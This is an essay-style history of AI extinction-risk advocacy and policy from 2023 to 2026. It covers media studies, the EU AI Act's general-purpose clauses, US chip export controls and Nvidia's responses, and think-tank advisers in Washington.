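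Swedish opinion pieces focused on short-term AI risks more often than on long-term ones such as extinction, even though anyone with a strong view can submit an article. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three of the researchers read them and recorded whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete present problem), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk. They counted 31 pieces on short-term risk, 11 on long-term risk and 32 on neither. The number of pieces rose markedly from January 2023, and most of the growth in discussion of risk was about short-term risks.

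A very small group wrote the 11 long-term pieces. One mathematician wrote four of them, and no politician or computer scientist wrote or co-wrote any. The total of 74 is too small for precise conclusions, but extinction risk should have been more likely to dominate the debate in Sweden than elsewhere, because Max Tegmark, who started the pause letter, is Swedish, and the mathematician Olle Häggström was also warning publicly about the pace of AI development.

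In Sweden, at least, the argument over whether extinction risk distracts from present harms was under way before the famous letters. On 18 February 2023, a month before the pause letter, *Göteborgs-Posten* ran a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran a reply headlined, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the Swedish study and left the coding of the reply to a colleague.

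### Four warnings in ten weeks

In a letter of 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it at first, and nearly 3,000 had signed by the time the commentary *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* came out. On 29 March, Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* that a pause was not enough and that AI development should be shut down. On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers.

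The fourth warning came on 30 May, when Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it. They included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

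The March letter demanded much more than the May statement but had no support from executives at the major AI companies, as the Los Angeles Times (2023) pointed out. Executives at those companies did sign the May statement, which did not ask them to do anything. The 2017 Asilomar principles had attracted companies in the same way. The May signatories did at least say plainly that the technology might kill everyone, which was more than they had agreed to at Asilomar.

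Journalists covered the statement widely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* lists the *New York Times*, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the outlets that ran it. Yet a writer for CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated it as just another headline, with far less alarm than some of the experts felt. Expecting newsrooms to share the signatories' fear is a high standard, but the figures on coverage also support the complaint.

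Repeating the earlier calculation for extinction risk would require monthly counts of articles that mention it, which none of these media studies reports. The available totals suggest that such articles were a small part of AI coverage. A University of Nottingham blog post reported just over 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk from 2005 to the autumn of 2023, with a clear rise from about 2017. Ryazanov and colleagues found about 5,000 articles mentioning AI in six months on only 18 sites. The databases differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is very wide.

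Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered more countries and a longer period. They had a language model extract 47,731 descriptions of harm from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and sorted them into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. Societal risks came first, followed by legal risks, unsafe content and effects on how people think.

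Search data show a similar pattern among the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the May statement and the British government's AI summit that November. The limited interest in existential risk rose in the spring and had fallen back by the end of the year. Trippenbach and colleagues want advocates to campaign on jobs and children instead, so they have a reason to stress this finding, but it agrees with the media studies, which were not making that case.

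So extinction risk got much less attention than AI did, and for different reasons. The same institute organised open letters in 2015 and 2023, Musk signed both, and the BBC and the *Financial Times* covered the first one too, but the 2023 letter was a much bigger event. By then millions of people had used a product that seemed to justify taking the subject seriously, and the letter named a model that had come out eight days earlier. It also made a far more drastic request, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole difference. But it is hard to imagine a demand to pause the training of GPT-3 getting a similar reception in 2020.

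Events outside advocates' control therefore created the opening, and advocates chose how to use it. Some alarming stories would have appeared without them. In February the *New York Times* ran one in which Bing's chatbot said that it wanted to be alive, and on 12 March its columnist Ezra Klein wrote that many AI experts believed the technology might pose an existential risk. After that, the biggest stories about extinction were about what particular people did. Hinton could have retired without giving interviews, and Hendrycks could have kept his sentence private. A reasonable guess is that products caused most coverage of AI, including its ordinary dangers, while advocates and worried scientists caused most coverage of extinction.

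The warnings also attracted critics, which matters for the third step of the defence. Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers at the DAIR Institute responded to the March pause letter with a statement asking people to concentrate on concrete risks. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that after the May statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated that the publicity might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper noted that social media companies had asked for regulation in a similar way. Reports soon after the March letter that Musk was backing a rival chatbot, "TruthGPT", had not helped the letter's case.

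These critics were responding to a letter and a statement, and the release of ChatGPT alone would have given them nothing to respond to. They did not oppose AI safety rules, and many wanted strict ones for other reasons. Questions about who paid for the warnings would come up again, as would the claim in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that two small communities, rationalists and effective altruists, had shaped the whole discussion of AI risk. That claim is roughly right about who started the discussion of extinction, but it overstates how much of the wider discussion was about extinction.

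### The fear of succeeding too early

Some people who agreed with the warnings were uneasy about their success. In June 2023 one of them, who thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away and perhaps 20 or 30, described how it might backfire. Journalists were conveying great urgency, and politicians and famous scientists were staking their reputations on the danger. If by 2028 AI had brought large benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, the excitement of 2023 would look silly, and leaders would be hardest to persuade just as the real danger approached.

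The suggested precautions were modest. Advocates should say openly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive and that it may take more than a decade. They should not gloat, and they should cooperate with researchers who study present harms, who might well end up looking right. They should also remember that most AI researchers had not signed anything and probably still disagreed, so significant pushback might be coming.

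The main reply was that even if the most dangerous systems were 20 years off, AI in 2033 would be doing impressive things and people would expect more to come, so hardly anyone would look back on 2023 as a false alarm. The author accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another participant thought it misjudged politics, because impressive and useful products would make AI seem harmless, especially if human feedback kept chatbots polite, and critics would accuse the "doomers" of having delayed something wonderful. Any opposition to AI, in this view, would probably be about lost jobs and misinformation, and it might restrict how companies used AI without making the most capable systems safer. A third person doubted that the public would ever see AI as free of risk, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

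Later events have given some support to the last two views. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with press reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Harm to individuals drew the public attention that the letters had not, though to a different problem. The June 2023 warning concerns a period that is not yet over, and it depends on AI development going slowly. Its weakness was assuming that a backlash would come from disappointment, when people could also oppose the advocates because they took the warnings seriously and expected rules to follow.

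### Officials moved before voters

Officials took up AI within months of ChatGPT's release. Around the time of the pause letter, US senator Chris Murphy was calling for transparency and accountability from technology companies, according to *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*. On 4 May the White House met the heads of large technology companies to discuss responsible innovation. Xian and colleagues found a surge of articles on regulation and security in the following week, which they think the meeting may have caused. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reports that by the end of the month Altman had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and had supported making companies register their most capable models for a government licence.

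It is hard to say how far AI would have risen on the political agenda without the public warnings. The White House would surely have wanted to meet the companies that spring even without the letter, since their products were in the news every day. But the meeting took place six weeks after the letter and three days after the news about Hinton, so the timing doesn't show whether the pressure came from the products or the warnings. The wording of the Biden administration's new strategic plan for AI research is more informative. The plan called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't explain that phrase. Someone who knew the AI risk literature, or had spoken to people who did, probably influenced the wording, perhaps through public warnings, quiet advice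 or both.

In Sweden, media attention rose without much response from politicians. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI and find that academics led the debate in the newspapers. About a dozen of the 74 opinion pieces were by politicians, and most of those made no argument about risk. The European Union was making the important rules, so national politicians may have felt they had little to do.

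Voters were further behind, and about half said in an April 2023 Fox News poll that they were not very or not at all familiar with AI programs like ChatGPT. But when YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the wording of the May statement in July 2023, 70% agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026). Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, so the people with the most education were less inclined to worry, as in Monmouth's 2015 poll.

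The 70% figure does not show that the warnings changed many minds. Monmouth had already found 55% worried in January, before any of the four warnings, and the two questions are too different to treat the gap as a trend. Respondents can also agree to any number of "global priorities" without giving anything up.

The result is different when people have to compare AI with other problems. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment on a list of important problems. If AI ranked that low after two and a half years of heavy coverage, it can hardly have decided many votes in 2023, when half of American voters barely knew what ChatGPT was.

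## Two rules prepared before ChatGPT: the EU's general-purpose AI clauses and the US chip controls

Before the public warnings of spring 2023, European governments had agreed that developers of systems like ChatGPT should have some legal duties, and the United States had stopped its companies from selling China their best AI chips. Officials drafted these rules in 2021 and 2022, when few journalists or voters took an interest, so both were framed early. They later met determined opponents.

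### From an exemption to a duty

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the Council and the elected Parliament then each adopt a position. Negotiators settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council represents national governments, and a different country chairs it every six months.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. Software for screening job applicants would be subject to strict requirements, and a spam filter to almost none. The proposal had no category for general-purpose systems, which other companies can build into thousands of products. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission thought it unnecessary to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

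The Future of Life Institute used the August 2021 public consultation to point out the gap, according to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), existential risk researchers at Cambridge, answered the same consultation. The first result, a November 2021 proposal from Slovenia, then chairing the Council, was close to the opposite of what the institute wanted. Under it, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not in itself trigger any of the law's requirements (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). Uuk, who runs the institute's European policy work, describes the proposal as an early hint that such systems needed their own treatment, which is generous, because the proposal would have exempted them.

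France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the draft's position on general-purpose AI in May. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows that the new draft covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their developers a reduced set of duties. Developers would have checked their own compliance. Even so, Schyns found that some governments wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law.

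The institute had put general-purpose systems first in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) that March. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a shorter paper published in May, argued mainly from fairness and product safety. It warned that if the law ignored developers, small European firms would have to make American systems comply without knowing how they worked. A single flaw could spread to hundreds of products, and GPT-3 had already shown bias against Muslims. The institute asked for an outside body to assess each system before sale, which was more than France proposed. Although the institute was founded out of concern about catastrophe, it did not argue from extinction risk in the paper and chose reasons that a trade official could use.

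### Opponents arrived without any publicity

Companies objected to the EU's general-purpose AI clauses before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022 a Google vice-president told a Brussels conference, which Google had sponsored, that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. In July Google told the Commission in writing that complying with some of those rules "would be difficult or impossible". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next to chair the Council, that the law did not need a section on general-purpose AI.

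OpenAI took the same side. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a report for *TIME*, draws on documents obtained from the Commission. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022 and, according to the official record, worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI later said that policymakers had asked for the paper.

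This lobbying counts against the second step in the defence of quiet work, that attention brings organised opposition. Here opposition came with hardly any media attention, because companies read draft laws whether or not newspapers cover them. Quiet work may still have spared the institute a public fight, but companies noticed the clauses anyway.

The clauses survived in a weaker form. By September 2022 the Czech draft, circulated by the Council of the EU (2022), had a separate section on general-purpose systems. Governments adopted their common position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. According to the press release reproduced as *Council of EU* (2022), some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written a further legal act. Schyns called postponing the question a win for the large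 companies. The position was also the first in which the governments agreed that developers of these systems should have duties. ChatGPT cannot have been the reason, since the section already existed by September.

### What ChatGPT changed in Parliament

In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight, including ChatGPT, as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities, although in 2022 the institute had credited him with suggesting that the law cover general-purpose systems by default. He could support the general principle and still object once a proposal named a popular product.

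Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings about AI that members of Parliament had registered for 2023 by 12 October. Industry and trade associations took part in two-thirds of them, up from 56% in 2019–2022. March had 67 meetings, while the other months averaged about 25. The group attributes the peak to the proposal. But GPT-4 and the pause letter came out in the same month, and the count includes meetings with academics and campaigners, so the timing is suggestive at best. The count also measures access rather than influence.

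Parliament's position of June 2023 went further than the Council's by putting duties directly on developers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to show how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, rights and democracy, and developers of generative models would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. The position was narrower than the March proposal because general-purpose systems would no longer count as high-risk by default. Parliament had also dropped the amendment that OpenAI disliked. Perrigo quotes a campaigner who said "They got what they asked for", which is true of that amendment, though Google and Microsoft had wanted much the same thing and some members had doubts of their own.

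Researchers who disagreed with the institute about extinction also wanted these clauses. Timnit Gebru, who criticised the pause letter that spring, helped lead a brief that argued against exempting general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute published the brief, which had over 50 signatories. This agreement probably helped, because members of Parliament could vote for the text without choosing between the two camps.

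The institute's reasons changed after ChatGPT. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), which advised the trilogue negotiators, opened with warnings from prominent scientists about the safety threat from advanced AI. By October the negotiators were considering a top tier for models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood". The idea had failed earlier, when a lone insider raised it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the Commission's expert group of 2018–19, had proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence, and Corporate Europe Observatory says that nobody took him seriously.

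### France changes sides

European governments posed the most serious threat to the clauses. The French start-up Mistral, founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha raised $500 million that autumn. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. In November France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

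Eighteen months earlier, France had written the first draft that put duties on the same kind of system. The comparison is a little unfair, because a country chairing the Council is supposed to seek compromises as well as pursue its own interests. Still, the French government did not stick to the early framing of the duties as a fair division of responsibility once it had a French company to protect. Google and Microsoft had been asking for weaker duties since 2022, and protecting a French company gave ministers a much more attractive reason to agree.

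The legislative procedure protected the clauses better than their framing did. By November, both the Council and Parliament had formal positions that included duties for general-purpose AI, so France could not remove them without Parliament's consent. A long deadlock could have killed the whole law, because European elections were due the following June. The negotiators reached a deal in December.

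The deal sets two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft or tampering. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the last days of the talks, excused developers of openly published models from most duties. That suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly.

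Article 51 of the final Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic that a computer carries out. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or one thirty-second of the threshold. The strictest duties would thus not have applied automatically to the model that OpenAI was defending in 2022. The Commission can designate a model below the line, and a developer above it can contest the presumption.

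Uuk thinks the gap was already known and that ChatGPT made it impossible to ignore. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the Act inside the Commission, is more critical. In a newspaper interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he blames ChatGPT's timing for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". The essay connects these with the pause letter and with a speech in which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction. The two accounts mostly fit together. The quiet work of 2021 and 2022 had established that developers should have duties, and the top tier was added after the public warnings, though nobody can say whether it would have been added without them.

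### The code and the Omnibus

The Act left the details to a code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance, and lobbying shifted to that code. In March 2025 lawmakers who had worked on the Act told Meyer (2025) that they feared the Commission would dilute the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta refused to sign without significant changes and that Google cast doubt on its participation.

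The code came out on 10 July 2025. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The institute's original concern is plainest in that chapter, which lists loss of control over a model as one of the systemic risks that developers must assess. The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order a model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules.

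The Omnibus, a law to simplify the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. Talks on it had broken down at one point over machinery and medical devices, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The law also banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. Council of the EU (2026) shows that both sides wanted to keep these bans narrow. The start date for enforcement against general-purpose models did not change.

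The general-purpose AI clauses are in force, although the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include them, while the high-risk duties at the centre of that proposal are late. How the rules were framed may have had little to do with this. Most large developers had already accepted the code, whereas the high-risk duties affected manufacturers in every member state and depended on technical standards that were not ready.

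### The chip controls and the people who prepared them

The US Commerce Department issued its chip controls on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Exporters now needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse, to send China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The stated reasons were military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, and did not include extinction risk. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

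Some of the people behind the chip controls did know the AI risk literature. In 2019 Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote the chapter on superintelligence policy with Bostrom and Dafoe, published a paper recommending controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Matheny, Khan and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, went to work on technology policy in the Biden White House in 2021.

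This is a clear case of quiet preparation, since the research and staff were in place before the decision. That does not show that CSET caused the controls. The US government had been restricting chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei since the first Trump administration, and a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, had also recommended equipment controls. CSET probably influenced the design of the controls more than the decision to confront China.

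### How Nvidia answered

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, first responded by redesigning its chips to avoid the controls. The 2022 rule covered only chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. In October 2023 the department removed the speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough.

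| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The A800 was an A100 with a slower link, and Nvidia began selling it in China within about a month of the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed in the same way. After the 2023 change, Nvidia produced the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is good at running trained models.

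The political campaign had more success after Donald Trump returned to office. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a wider rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and the new administration dropped it in May. The government had also begun requiring a licence for the H20 in April, which Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and encouraged Chinese rivals. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that it would get licences for the H20. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

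On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider H200 sales case by case. The H200's performance score is about 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 2023 limit. Congress could have resisted by making chipmakers serve American buyers first, but in December 2025 it left that proposal, which Nvidia opposed, out of the annual defence bill.

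### Framing or legal text

The debate over the chip controls was still about national security, but that no longer protected the policy, because Huang also made a security argument rather than claiming that trade mattered more. He said that China would be less dangerous if its developers relied on American technology, which is close to the dependence that Khan and Flynn had wanted to preserve by other means. Both sides now accepted that the question was how to stay ahead of China, so appealing to national security no longer settled whether to sell the chips.

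The legal form explains more, because the chip controls are regulations that the executive can rewrite, and the licensing system lets officials make exceptions without changing the rules. One president could therefore undo in a few months what another had built over three years. Changing the AI Act takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the member states' governments, so even three of the largest member states had to settle for weaker duties. Opponents of a statute need many more people to agree with them, although delay or weak enforcement can still make it less effective.

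This does little to support the rival claim about early publicity. In Europe the 2022 framing gave way to competitiveness and then partly to safety, while in Washington the framing lasted but the other side came to use it. Text already in a statute, or on its way into one, survived opposition best. That is a reason to have proposals and expert staff ready early, which both the critics of 2023 and the defenders of quiet work could accept. Neither case shows what a public campaign in 2021 would have done, because nobody ran one.

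Both cases also succeeded, at least in that governments adopted a rule. Quiet proposals that failed, like Metzinger's red lines, leave much less of a record, so two adopted rules are weak evidence of how often quiet preparation works.

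## Advisers inside government in Washington and London, 2023 to 2026

The people who prepared the EU's clauses and the chip controls worked with little press attention, but by October 2023 AI was one of the busiest subjects in Congress. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded groups had opened in the capital within months. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. ChatGPT had increased both the demand for quiet advice and the number of people who wanted to know where it came from.

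### Fellows and drafts

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements in government and think tanks. The placements usually last one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, says the institute is needed because government hires slowly and pays scientists much less than companies do.

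In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into AI regulation with three other senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

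RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, tried to influence White House policy on AI. Jason Matheny had left the Biden administration in 2022 to run it. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's centre on technology and security, gave a Senate subcommittee six policy recommendations on AI. The next month, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a White House action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October.

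Section 4 of the order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report on the training of their largest models and share the results of safety tests. The general threshold for reporting was $10^{26}$ operations of training computation, ten times the figure the EU later chose and more than 300 times what was used to train GPT-3. Probably no model had reached it when Biden signed the order, so the requirement would begin to matter with the companies' next models.

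How much of this RAND wrote is disputed. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, that relies heavily on a second Politico report, from December 2023. Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mostly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, though the letter gives that reply only in Cruz's unfriendly paraphrase. Cruz added that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations.

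The overlap is good evidence of influence, but RAND and the White House had been exchanging staff and ideas for years and may simply have agreed. Others contributed too. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, credited Barack Obama with helping to shape the thinking behind the order, in remarks repeated by Blaze News. RAND probably contributed a lot to the rules on testing and reporting, but little to the rest of the very long order.

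### What exposed the work, and what that cost

Politico's second report came out less than seven weeks after Biden signed. Before ChatGPT, such details took much longer to surface. While Matheny was at the White House in 2021 and 2022, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded. Buchanan's appointment was public, but the documents describing his employment were not published until April 2026, in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Hardly any reporter had a reason to ask for them in 2021.

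Lazzaro exaggerated in calling Open Philanthropy's influence covert. Alstott made his recommendations at a public hearing. Cruz's footnotes cite Open Philanthropy's web pages for its grants to RAND, and Horizon's web page for the names of its fellows, all of which anyone could have looked up. The reporters' contribution was to connect the grants to particular offices and drafts, which was reasonable.

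The critics agreed on little except that AI companies stood to gain. Politico's sources feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would bind companies now. Cruz complained of too many rules, and wrote that the order would let officials control speech through "woke AI 'safety' standards" and would protect established AI companies from competition.

That belief had some basis. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna, was a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round in 2021. Matheny sat on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors while RAND was helping with rules that would apply to Anthropic. The trust's members had no financial stake in the company, but reporters could not be expected to ignore his position. Cruz was still citing it in September 2024, although VentureBeat had noted that Matheny's term would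 end at the close of 2023. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, thought it improper for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funders had an interest.

Other charges were weaker. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but it was Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The documents on Buchanan show that Georgetown paid his salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers funded him while he was at the White House. Buchanan answered that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The *Washington Examiner* conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

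Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, by Cruz's count. That was a large sum for a cause few voters had heard of, but not enough to explain a takeover of Washington.

The first official consequence was a mild letter to NIST about research funding at its new AI Safety Institute, sent on 14 December 2023 by six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories, and *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (Nextgov, 2023) says they asked how the institute would award and oversee the money. Politico published its report on RAND a day later, so that report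 cannot have prompted the letter, but its October report may have. The committee had hosted a Horizon fellow, and two of the signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte, were among the members of Congress who knew most about technology. The six leaders were asking for ordinary diligence, and a well-prepared institute could have given a decent answer.

Cruz's letter, nine months later, was much more hostile. He gave Matheny two weeks to name every RAND employee who had worked on the order, every recent recruit from the federal government, and everyone at RAND whom another organisation had also paid since 2021. As a member of the minority, he could do little to force a reply, but the demand would have worried anyone considering such a job.

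Critics also targeted individuals. Paul Christiano, the co-inventor of training from human feedback, joined the US institute in 2024 to lead its work on safety. He had publicly estimated a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human level, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* used the estimate against him. Critics could easily quote Christiano because he had been open about his views, whereas they could complain of concealment at RAND and Horizon.

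### Insiders argue about concealment

Politico's first report came out just as people in the field were arguing about the same thing. Conjecture, an AI company in London, had accused many of them of lying about their beliefs. In November 2023 habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ discussed the accusation in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a written conversation on the site. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and had since moved to Washington, where she grew more sympathetic to the people Conjecture was attacking.

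OliviaJ had heard of a congressional office that took somebody less seriously after they mentioned extinction. She gave this little weight because she had expected it. Her better argument was that a meeting is too short to cover the many steps of reasoning between an AI takeover and the policy on an official's desk. She was therefore tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to something true that the official would grasp at once, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons.

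She admitted that this is misleading, because officials get a false picture of advisers' priorities if advisers rarely mention their main concern. Tone can mislead too, she wrote, since someone who talks about balancing innovation and safety may say nothing false, but "it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die". As a result, officials might mention catastrophic risk in a press release without taking it seriously enough to adopt the policies she thought necessary.

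habryka accepted most of her argument about short meetings, because he had the same trouble explaining his work to contractors and donors. He objected to something else. He had heard from many effective altruists in Washington that people recruited friends into important posts, asked them to play down how well they knew each other, and punished those who talked. OliviaJ had some experience of this herself. A few people in AI policy, though not in Washington, had asked her to understate their friendship, and she resented looking disloyal for being honest.

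He minded because of FTX, whose founder had pushed for favourable financial regulation using methods that habryka could not clearly tell apart from those of other effective altruists. He thought that after a fraud on that scale, the public was entitled to know who was connected to whom. He expected anyone who still hid their connections to fare badly if discovered, because people who uncover a hidden network cannot tell how far it extends and may decide to get rid of all of it.

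One of habryka's examples is unconvincing. When a senator asked Matheny how likely an AI apocalypse was and how soon it might come, Matheny said he didn't know. habryka took this as evasion, but nobody knows, and earlier that year some advocates had been urging each other to say so more often.

OliviaJ and habryka also disagreed about the case for quiet work. According to habryka, policy people had spent about five years telling everyone else to stay out of the media, and policy began to move only when others ignored them and published the letters of spring 2023. He thought this could have happened at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015. He also offered another explanation, that everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and did not claim to know which was right. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have warned loudly of extinction before ChatGPT without provoking the reaction people feared.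 But she conceded that the policy people would probably not have spoken first, and was glad that others had.

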